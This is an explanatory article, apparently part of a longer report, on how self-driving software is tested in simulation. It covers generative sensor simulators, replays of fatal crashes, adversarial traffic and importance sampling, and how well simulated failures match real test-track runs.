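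The model outputs camera images and lidar data. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, and Waymo then trained it further to turn what it had learned into the 3D measurements that Waymo's lidar sensors would produce. The model can also convert a dashcam video into camera and lidar data for the same scene. Waymo has not explained in detail how the model generates lidar data.

NVIDIA's OmniDreams generates camera images for simulated driving. NVIDIA built it from its general video model, Cosmos, and about 21,500 hours of driving. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the driving system sends its planned path to a separate simulator, AlpaSim, which calculates the new positions. Software then draws a simple diagram for each camera, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. OmniDreams turns random noise into realistic images in two steps, guided by the diagram, a text description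 and its own recent images. At the start of a run, it also receives one real image. NVIDIA describes only camera output, so a driving system that needs lidar data would have to get it from another source.

To stage the cut-in, an engineer moves the van's box into the ego vehicle's lane and types a description of heavy rain. A network generates the van's appearance, but AlpaSim still sets its position, so its path can be exact.

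### Where the physics can go wrong

The text description changes how the road looks but not how well the tyres grip it, so the developer has to change the grip separately. If the ego vehicle starts braking one and a half seconds after the van pulls out, it has to decelerate at 8 m/s² to stop in time. A vehicle model set for dry asphalt would allow that, but a real car on a wet road might manage only 5 m/s² and crash.

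NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams with some of the boxes missing, so that an engineer can add an unusual object without a box to the first image and the network will keep it moving plausibly. If a mattress falls off the van, the network predicts its path, and no part of the loop calculates the effect of its weight or air resistance. AlpaSim has no box for the mattress, so driving into it would presumably not register as a collision.

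OmniDreams also has a short memory. The four-camera version uses only its last 32 images, about one second of video, and the first image of the run. If a lorry hides the van for two seconds, the diagram still contains the van's box, but the van could reappear in a different colour.

Delays in the simulator matter most at motorway speed. The four-camera version generates images in batches of 16, each covering 0.53 seconds, and the movements of all vehicles must be fixed before a batch starts. If the van pulls out just after a batch starts, the driving system may be unable to respond until the next one, when the gap is over 4 m shorter. A system that would otherwise start braking after one second and need to decelerate at 4 m/s² could then need 8.6 m/s². The simulator might therefore show a crash that the same system would avoid on a real road. NVIDIA hopes to shorten the batches and eventually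 generate one image at a time.

### Which accuracy figures exist

Waymo's announcement of its world model contains videos but no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data, or how often the model fails to follow instructions. It is also unclear which situations Waymo has tested. A spokeswoman declined to tell a reporter whether it had simulated mass power outages or stopped school buses, which its cars had repeatedly passed in Austin. She said the model "can simulate virtually any scene", according to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

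NVIDIA tested OmniDreams on 1,000 clips held out of training. One measure was the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when they are more alike. NVIDIA also ran existing detection networks on the generated images to check whether vehicles and lane markings appeared where the diagram had put them.

| Measure | Slower image decoder | Faster image decoder |
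|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 24.8 | 45.4 |
| Vehicle detection (higher is better) | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| Lane detection (higher is better) | 0.828 | 0.813 |

On its research website, NVIDIA concludes that making the model run in real time did not reduce its quality. But the figures there come from the slower decoder, while the published speeds depend on the faster one. NVIDIA also gives no detection scores for the real versions of these clips, so readers cannot tell how much of the detectors' error comes from the generated images.

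Image quality also declines during a run. In a separate 20-second test, the Fréchet Video Distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A cut-in near the end would therefore test the driving system on less realistic images than a cut-in at the start.

NVIDIA ran four driving systems through 501 scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, its reconstruction software. The systems ranked in the same order both times by their total number of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA treats this as direct evidence that OmniDreams can stand in for the real world when comparing driving systems.

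That conclusion is too strong. The test involved no real car, and NVIDIA counted only incidents within 4 m of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. Three of the four systems were the same network with four, two or one cameras, so their ranking was easy to predict. The result is reasonable evidence that the two simulators agree about large differences between systems in fairly ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence about emergency swerves.

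Generated images don't make other traffic react, either. In a related test with NuRec, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving system had collisions in 6.9% of scenes, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 of those percentage points. NVIDIA doesn't explain why, but cars behind it would produce this pattern if they stuck to their recorded tracks.

OmniDreams produces better images than NuRec farther from the recorded path. NVIDIA replayed the same drives in both simulators and found similar image quality close to the original route, but NuRec's images became much worse as the car moved away from it. However, OmniDreams needs several of NVIDIA's fastest data-centre chips to generate four camera views in real time.

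Developers can also combine the two methods. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to repair reconstructed images. The geometry comes from a real recording, and the network only fills in the damaged parts. In the cut-in, it could restore the van's blurred back doors after the ego vehicle swerves. It might also add a false brake light or remove a real one. NVIDIA has published examples of successful repairs but no figures for how often such mistakes occur.

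## Where do dangerous scenarios come from, and how are rare failures found?

A simulator can stage almost any cut-in, but someone must first choose the gap, the speeds and when the other vehicle pulls out. Developers base many of these choices on real events, such as crashes, near misses and moments when a test driver took control. They also run automated searches for situations in which the driving system fails. A search may find a hundred crashes in an afternoon, but estimating how often they would happen on the road takes further work.

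### Crash reports and dashcam videos

Police usually describe a crash in words and a diagram. *CrashAgent* (2025) presents software that turns crash reports from NHTSA into simulated scenarios. It rebuilt one crash in which a vehicle hit a deer that had suddenly crossed the road. The software can also add vehicles that were not in the original crash, or change the ego vehicle's behaviour so it avoids the crash. The paper gives examples of the NHTSA reconstructions but no error rate for them, so it is unclear how often the software gets a speed or a distance wrong.

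Many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are never reported to the police or an insurer, but dashcams capture some of them. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) describes 335 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists in six American cities. The data came from the dashcam company Nexar, which had more than 500 million miles of driving data. Waymo and Nexar reconstructed the speeds and angles of each collision and estimated the risk of injury. The risk varied with whether the vehicle was turning, whether the driver had a clear view and whether the other person had done something surprising. Developers can use such patterns to decide which variations of a scenario to simulate.

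### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) studied what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving in real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Records were available for 92. The researchers had 72 crashes left after excluding roads with speed limits above 45 mph, places without a suitable map, and roles the software could not take, such as riding a motorcycle or driving a heavy lorry.

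The software replaced either the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, or the responder, who had to react to it. If one driver ran a red light and hit another, for example, the software drove the car that ran the light in one run and the car with the green light in the next. There were 52 initiator roles and 39 responder roles.

An engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for. If the original driver was speeding, a car that obeys the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the crash by luck. To prevent this, the researchers set the software's starting point so that a collision would still happen if the software did not react. That point was also far enough away for the other vehicle to be out of sensor range. The other road user never tried to avoid the crash.

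| Type of crash | Initiator: avoided | Responder: avoided | Responder: less severe | Responder: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | none | none | none |
| Rear-end | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

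In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, a driver turned left across its path at the last moment. The software reduced the impact speed by 19% to 66%, in one case from 39 to 13 mph. In 20 of the 32 responder crashes it avoided, it needed neither hard braking nor sharp steering, often because it had slowed down early.

To get its perfect initiator score, the software mostly had to stop at red lights, give way and stay in its lane. This would prevent real deaths, but it is an easy test for software, which cannot be drunk or fall asleep. The sample also contains only situations in which a human had failed, so it leaves out those that people handle well and the software might not. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may cause its own kinds of crashes.

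The results also depend on the assumptions that the roads were dry and the sensors performed at their average level. Most of the surrounding traffic was missing from the simulation because the police had not recorded it, so a parked lorry could have hidden a pedestrian in the real crash but not in the simulated one. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. The repeats hardly differed, which shows that the simulator was consistent but not that the reconstruction was right. Some of the junction crashes were avoided so narrowly that a slightly different speed or position could have changed the outcome.

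### Would an attentive human have done as well?

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, which makes them a low standard for comparison. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the software instead with the model of an attentive, sober driver from Waymo's collision-avoidance tests. In the 16 responder cases where the software had needed urgent evasive action, it prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

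A difference of two crashes in 16 is too small to prove much, although the software also had a lower injury risk in every case. The human model's score suggests that any attentive driver could have avoided most of these crashes, so much of the benefit may come from replacing impaired or distracted drivers. The model approached each conflict at the speed the Waymo software had chosen, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person would have driven more or less cautiously beforehand. Scanlon and colleagues had already released these results in a 2022 white paper, before the paper was published.

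Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has made similar claims with much less detail. Beuse (2023), in *Preventing fatal collisions*, examines fatal lorry crashes between Dallas and Houston and reports that Aurora's software would have prevented all 29 in which it could have replaced the initiator. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) adds 14 fatal crashes on a Californian motorway and reports that the software would have caused none of them. Aurora notes that the simulated details may differ from the original crashes, and it gives no success rate for the responder role. These claims are plausible for the same reason as Waymo's perfect initiator score, and they provide equally limited evidence about the software's own mistakes.

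### Near misses and takeovers

Developers need recordings of the software driving to find mistakes that only the software makes. Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes. A car can be programmed to save the last few seconds of data whenever it brakes hard, but this misses dangers that the software does not detect. If the software fails to detect a cyclist and the car passes 30 cm away at full speed, the car does not brake hard, so the data is not saved.

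A test driver who takes control may catch such a case, but then nobody sees what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates it. Waymo gives the software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover, then simulates how the car would have continued and, if necessary, how other road users would have reacted. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's 6.1 million miles in 2019 produced 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. Counting only the real contacts would have missed more than half the total, although each simulated contact depends on a guess about other people's behaviour. A developer gradually loses this source as its fleet becomes driverless, because cars with nobody at the wheel provide no takeovers.

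Old recordings are also useful for checking new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al.) explains that Waymo replays large volumes of past driving with each candidate version. This can expose unknown failures and abilities lost in an update.

### Driving with the network's eyes

In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) at the University of Wuppertal collected perception failures in the CARLA simulator instead of on the road. They built a rig with two seats, two steering wheels and two screens, all connected to one simulated car. A segmentation network assigned every pixel of the camera image to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. One person drove while seeing only the resulting coloured map, with the speed and traffic-light phase added. The other watched the original image and braked or steered when the situation became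 dangerous.

If the network showed a pedestrian as road, the driver had no reason to stop and the second person had to intervene. The computer then saved the previous three seconds. This setup separates perception from planning, because a competent human makes all the driving decisions and most of the remaining danger should come from what the network failed to show. The separation isn't perfect, because the drivers gradually learned to ignore patches that flickered into view, which a planning program might have braked for.

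Kowol and colleagues stopped training the network early so that it would make more mistakes. The second person intervened every 3.34 km on average. They contrast this with one accident per 67,620 km for real self-driving cars, but their figure is for interventions, not accidents, and comes from a purposely weak network.

They collected 1,500 images from 50 situations involving pedestrians and replaced 1,500 images in the original training data with them. They then fully trained new networks. Because the new images contained more pedestrians, they also trained a comparison network on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels. The score below is the area where predicted and true pedestrian pixels overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect.

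| Training data | Score in dangerous scenes | Score in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.460 | 0.494 |
| Ordinary scenes with more pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 |
| Some images replaced with rig recordings | 0.568 | 0.538 |

Training on the rig recordings gave the best result in dangerous scenes, but training on extra pedestrians alone achieved about three quarters of the same improvement over the original network. According to the paper's text, adding pedestrians did not help, but its figures contradict this. In ordinary scenes, the network trained on the rig recordings did slightly worse than the one trained on extra pedestrians. The test used only 21 dangerous scenes, made in the same simulator, so it is modest evidence that the method finds useful training examples, and it does not yet show whether they help on real streets.

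### Letting a computer search

People find failures slowly and tend to look where they expect them. A computer can run thousands of variations if it has a description to vary. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes an overtaking manoeuvre only by its main conditions. One car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on the left and ends up 5 to 10 m ahead in the original lane. The software works out a sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies the description, turns it into realistic paths and checks that the finished simulation still matches the description. Choosing different values within the ranges produces different runs.

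The simplest search picks the values at random. In the earlier cut-in, the ego vehicle closes on the van at 8 m/s. If the car needs one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it uses up 8 m of the gap before braking and another 5.3 m while braking, so it hits the van if the gap is below 13.3 m. If the computer picks gaps evenly between 10 and 100 m, fewer than 4% of the runs end in a crash, and most of the computing time goes on runs without one.

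An optimiser uses information from runs without a crash by recording the clearance, the smallest distance between the two vehicles during a run. A gap of 40 m leaves 26.7 m of clearance and a gap of 20 m leaves 6.7 m, so the optimiser tries shorter gaps. By repeatedly halving the range, it can find the gap at which crashes begin to within a metre in seven runs. Researchers used the search tools Scenic and VerifAI in a similar way before testing simulated failures on the GoMentum test track in California.

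The search gets harder with more variables. The car may brake for a short gap but swerve for a medium one, so clearance can rise and fall several times. An optimiser that only follows falling clearance might stop at a near miss and never reach a crash elsewhere. Mixing in random runs reduces this risk.

Real crashes can be a good starting point for dangerous scenarios. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) puts a simulated self-driving car into scenarios based on crashes while the other vehicle follows a fixed path. It grades each run by a form of time to collision, from zero for a crash to more than two seconds for a run without significant risk. The other vehicle can't react, as in any replay, so some of the crashes may be false alarms.

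A more powerful approach is to train the surrounding traffic to cause crashes. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a network this way to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes left or right or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration. These 33 options per vehicle gave about 1.4 trillion possible combinations at every step. The network earned 20 points when the self-driving car crashed and nothing otherwise.

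Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task because crashes were too rare to learn from. The researchers then removed every time step at which a crash was not a realistic prospect, which left 0.7% of the time steps. Trained on the rest, the network learned to cause more crashes. Liu and Feng analysed the same filtering idea, but applied to the self-driving car instead of the attacking traffic.

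### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A network rewarded only for crashes may learn to ram the ego vehicle. If the van pulls out 3 m ahead, even a car that reacted instantly would have to brake at 10.7 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. Developers learn almost nothing about the software from such a crash. Training on many such crashes could do harm, for instance by teaching the car to brake whenever a van comes near.

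*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) proposes a test for sorting these crashes. The simulator rewinds from the crash by the car's minimum reaction time and reruns the ending with a modified planner. If the modified planner avoids the crash, the developer keeps the case as a failure worth fixing, and otherwise discards it. Rewinding only a short time keeps the situation the same, but the test can miss an earlier mistake. A car that has followed a lorry too closely for ten seconds may be unable to avoid a crash half a second before it happens, although keeping a longer distance would have prevented it.

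Another approach is to make the attacking vehicles drive more like people. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) rewards the attacking vehicle both for causing a collision and for resembling real driving data. It gives realism at least as much weight as collisions, and usually more. This discourages ramming, but it also treats behaviour that is rare in the data as unrealistic. People do occasionally drive the wrong way on a motorway, for example, but a network trained to imitate ordinary traffic would be unlikely to do so.

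The two constraints address different problems. An avoidable crash can involve behaviour that no human driver would show, and a manoeuvre typical of human drivers can make a crash unavoidable. To decide what to repair, a developer mainly needs to know whether better software would have avoided the crash. The urgency of the repair depends more on how often people drive that way.

### From staged crashes to a crash rate

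A car that crashes in one of every ten test runs against hostile traffic will crash less often in normal traffic. Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the normal crash rate from the test results. It gives a crash less weight the more often its scenario appeared in the test than it would in normal traffic.

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let C(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. After n test runs, the estimated crash rate is

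P ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ C(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If a certain cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test as in normal traffic, a crash in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is right on average as long as the test includes every kind of crash that can happen in normal traffic.

Suppose the true crash rate, P, is one in a million encounters. With plain sampling over n runs, the typical relative error of the estimate is √((1 − P)/(nP)), or about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs.

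Now suppose the test traffic causes a crash in one run out of ten and all the crashes have the same weight. Each crash's weight must be 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The relative error is √(0.9/(0.1n)), which reaches 10% after 900 runs. About 90 of them end in a crash, and 90 × 0.00001/900 gives the true rate of one in a million. The test needs about 110,000 times fewer runs.

One way to create such traffic is to make every simulated driver more reckless. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used rule-based drivers with aggressive settings, then applied weights to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. But the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its individual decisions, so it can vary enormously. If each of 100 decisions has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of the run can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000.

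*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a way to limit this. The test changes only the critical decisions, such as the van's choice to pull out. All other traffic decisions have the same probability in p and q, so they cancel out of the weight.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Equal weights are an ideal case. Suppose half of the real crashes involve cut-ins and half involve debris on the road. The test traffic causes a cut-in crash in one run in ten, but a debris crash in only one in 10,000. To give the right average, each cut-in crash needs a weight of 0.000005 and each debris crash a weight of 0.005, a thousand times as much.

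After 900 runs, there is a 91% chance that no debris crash has occurred. In that case, the developer sees about 90 cut-in crashes and estimates a rate of one in two million, half the true value. The estimate appears accurate to within about 10% because the data contain no sign of the missing debris crashes. A single debris crash would raise the estimate to about six times the true rate. Reducing the actual error to 10% takes about 250,000 runs.

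More runs eventually solve that problem, but they do not correct a wrong traffic model. The weights depend on p(x), the probability of each manoeuvre in normal traffic, which developers have to estimate from recordings. If real drivers make the dangerous cut-in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be a third of the true rate. Smaller errors can have the same effect when a crash takes several steps. If the model underestimates the probability of each of five successive decisions by 20%, its combined probability will be 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the true value.

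Rare manoeuvres cause the largest errors because the recordings contain few examples of them. Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs, but it therefore still needs a lot of real driving data to establish how people behave.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues combined trained attackers with importance sampling. In their main experiments, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time. A network determines when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, which one, and with what probability. Because the network sets this probability, the researchers can calculate the importance weight of every crash.

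A run without a crash earns the network nothing, and a run with a crash earns it a penalty based on the run's weight. Simply rewarding the network for crashes would have produced the uneven weights described above. Averaged over the training runs, the penalty is the sum of C(x)·p(x)²/q(x) over all scenarios, which determines the random error of the estimate. The network reduces this sum by making the important crashes more common in the test.

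When the network learned from traffic it controlled, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers therefore collected the training runs with a separate, fixed driving policy. They again discarded the harmless moments, which gave the method its name, dense reinforcement learning.

In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 m on a two-lane motorway. The researchers compared the trained traffic with simulated normal traffic:

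| Measure | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per run, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Runs needed for the chosen precision | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

The trained traffic needed about 2,100 times fewer runs. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, so the speed-up would have been about 20,000 with equal weights. The uneven weights reduced it by roughly nine tenths.

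After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the one from simulated normal traffic. That benchmark came from 234 million runs, but at that crash rate they would have included only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark could be off by about a third in either direction. It is even less precise for individual types of crash.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4 km motorway track at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and in the mock city at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The other vehicles existed only in the traffic simulator SUMO. A computer matched the real car's position to its simulated copy so the car and the virtual traffic could respond to each other. They report that, across the simulations and track tests, their method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

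This figure applies to the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate in a particular model of traffic. The researchers call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it agrees with simulated normal traffic, but that simulation may not match real roads. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that some of the data for Mcity's simulations come from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where driving may differ from that in other cities. The researchers concentrated on moving objects and road layout, according to *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, published by the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the work. They could extend the method to weather, but the reported speed-up does not cover a camera blinded by low sun or a pedestrian that the network mistakes for a signpost.

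### Adapting the traffic to the car

Test traffic that works well for one car may be inefficient for another. If the trained traffic specialises in cut-ins and a new car handles them well but merges poorly, most of its crashes will be rare in the test and have large weights. Feng and colleagues tried their traffic on a second simulated car without retraining it, and testing was still about 1,000 times faster than with normal traffic. Two simulated cars are too few to show that this will always work.

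Later research therefore adjusts the test to the car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the traffic to the vehicle under test and compares this with the earlier, fixed approach on three vehicle models. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* instead adjusts the calculation. A control variate is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and whose true average is already known. If its average over a set of runs is too high, the crash estimate is probably off as well, and the researchers can correct for it.

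Adaptation is especially useful when the software changes often, because an update can change which situations the software handles badly. But a developer needs some crashes or near-crashes to learn where the new version is weak, and safer software produces fewer of them.

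## Do failures found in simulation happen on a real vehicle?

Some failures found in simulation also happen on a real vehicle. In the most direct public comparison, a real car behaved unsafely in five of eight runs of situations that had been unsafe in simulation, and in one of 15 runs of situations that had been safe. These numbers are small, so it matters a lot how the researchers chose the situations and what they counted.

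### From 1,294 simulated crossings to a real junction

For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues drove around part of GoMentum Station, a test site near San Francisco, with lidar and cameras. They turned the recordings into a digital copy that included kerbs, buildings and bumps in the road surface. They loaded the copy into LGSVL, an open-source simulator, and connected the simulator to Apollo, a modular open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that uses neural networks to find obstacles in lidar data.

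In their scenario, the test car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses its path, hesitates partway and then continues. The pedestrian always walks in a straight line at 1 m/s. The search program varied the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m away, so the limit puts the pedestrian's centre 0.4 m from the car when directly in front of it and 1.55 m away when directly beside it.

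Roughly 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases (about 2%) were unsafe. The researchers tested seven of the cases on the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were borderline (safe, but with timings close to those of unsafe cases) and two were safe and surrounded by other safe cases. The researchers left out another group of unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

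The real car was a Lincoln MKZ, and the pedestrian was a dummy on a belt-driven plate. The equipment could not launch the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started a countdown when the car started moving and then released the dummy by hand. Setting up took eight people half a day. The runs took 10 to 15 minutes each and filled another half day. If all eight people stayed, each run took nearly three person-hours.

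| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
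| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The car hit the dummy once, in the first run of the first unsafe case. It braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally drove into it.

### How much do 23 runs prove?

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the unsafe simulated cases were also unsafe on the track and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe, but these are percentages of runs rather than cases. The 62.5% is five of eight track runs, which covered only two unsafe cases. The 93.3% is 14 of 15 runs, which include runs of the borderline cases.

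Rough 95% intervals for the two figures are 31% to 86% and 70% to 99%. These are too narrow, because they were calculated as if every run were independent. Four runs of the same crossing, with the same car and equipment, provide less information than one run of each of four different crossings. Also, one of the five unsafe runs missed the limit by only 6 cm.

Counting cases gives a fairer test. Of the seven cases, the two that were unsafe in simulation had the highest shares of unsafe runs on the track. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, those two cases would rank highest about once in 21 times. This is moderate evidence that the simulator can identify the more dangerous crossings, at least within one group of similar failures.

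Even with the 93.3% result, the simulator could miss many real failures, because it classed nearly all the cases as safe. If the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 unsafe cases and 85 of the 1,268 safe ones would be unsafe in reality, so most real failures would be among the cases that passed in simulation. The figure of 85 is probably much too high, since ten of the 15 safe runs used borderline cases. But a failure rate of only 1.3% among the safe cases would mean that the simulator missed as many real failures as it found. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 235 runs without a failure, or roughly 40 to 60 hours on the track.

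### Why the same crossing ended differently

The third borderline case had one of the largest simulated distances, 5.85 m. In the first track run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, with a time to collision of 0.75 seconds. In the other two runs it stayed 6.36 m and 5.73 m away, close to the simulated value. With only one track run, the simulated distance could have appeared either accurate or dangerously wrong.

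In 17 of the 23 track runs, the car kept farther from the dummy than it had in simulation, so the simulator was not simply too lenient. Fremont and colleagues list possible reasons for the differences, including errors in the car's starting position, the hand-released dummy, simplified physics, differences in the sensor data and Apollo running on a different computer.

To reduce the effect of the dummy's timing, they took the timings from four track runs with good position records, not including the near miss, and simulated each run again five times. They then compared the car's paths using two measures. The Skorokhod distance is the worst deviation in space or time, so a path that is 1 m off at one point, or one second late throughout, has a distance of 1. Dynamic time warping averages the deviation, so a path that is 1 m off at a single point scores close to 0, and one that is 1 m off everywhere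 scores 1.

| Comparison | Worst deviation | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Track run with its simulations | 5.1–10.9 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Simulations of the same run with each other | 1.1–3.7 | 0.2–0.4 |

Random variation in the simulator therefore explains only part of the difference. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully capture a slight uphill slope. The average deviation of about 1 m is larger than the amounts by which the two unsafe cases fell below the limit in simulation, 0.27 m and 0.59 m.

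A guarantee has to account for the worst deviation. If a real path could never differ from the simulated one by more than 5 m, a simulated distance of over 7.5 m would prove that the real car stays outside the 2.5 m limit (ignoring timing errors). None of the seven cases had a simulated distance above 5.95 m.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to find out what went wrong. In the run with the collision, Apollo's perception failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, Apollo detected the dummy but predicted it would walk around the car, so the car moved forward. In the other four, including the near miss, the planner kept switching between yielding and trying to go first.

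In the first of the two unsafe cases, perception caused the failure in one run and planning caused it in another. In the second, prediction caused one failure and planning caused two. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so a case that failed in both simulation and reality may have failed for different reasons in each. Fixing the simulated failure might therefore not stop the real car from hitting the dummy.

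### Newer tests with full-size cars

The Lincoln ran Apollo 3.5, from January 2019, because its hardware did not support a later version. The study's method is useful, but its results are a poor guide to how often current software fails. Newer systems still fail in some simulations with pedestrians. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the open-source system Autoware failed eight kinds of simulated scenario, including one in which a pedestrian crossed the street away from a crosswalk.

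A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), tested Autoware in simulation, then a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ on the Mcity test track to demonstrate the test procedure on real cars. A Tesla's performance cannot confirm or refute Autoware's simulated failures, so the study provides no new transfer rate to compare with GoMentum's.

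*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a real car with its simulation under matched conditions. The manoeuvres include the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins round and drives forwards. Because a failed J-turn can roll the car over, the researchers used simulation to choose the least risky place to test. The real car reached only 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation.

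On a bend of fixed radius, a car's rate of turn is proportional to its speed, so the speed difference alone would make the simulated rate 2.3 times as high. The researchers had to correct for speed before such rates matched, but they could compare measurements of the path's shape directly. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, since a real car leans more when it corners harder. Neither the simulated data nor the real data alone had revealed this defect.

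Another approach starts from ordinary drives. *Sim2Val* (2025) used events such as junctions, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end policy. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording, and then the policy drove for eight seconds in a closed loop. Simulated measurements, such as the distance to the nearest road user, correlated strongly with those from the real drives. The simulated results could therefore serve as a control variate for estimating real averages from fewer real drives.

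A strong correlation is useful for that purpose, but simulated and real tests can still produce different pass/fail results. If a simulator always adds a metre to the real distance, the correlation is perfect. But a car that comes within 0.5 m of a cyclist would appear to stay 1.5 m away, and would wrongly pass a test that requires 1 m. The events in this study were also mostly routine, and similar behaviour on an ordinary bend is weak evidence that behaviour would be similar in an emergency.

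The software in the car can differ from the software tested in simulation. A practitioner interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study at several companies, noted that a network can behave differently after engineers convert it for the car's smaller computer. They may round its weights to fewer digits, remove some of its connections or train a smaller network to copy it, and its response time may also change. Participants described rerunning the simulations after such changes.

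### Identical simulations that end differently

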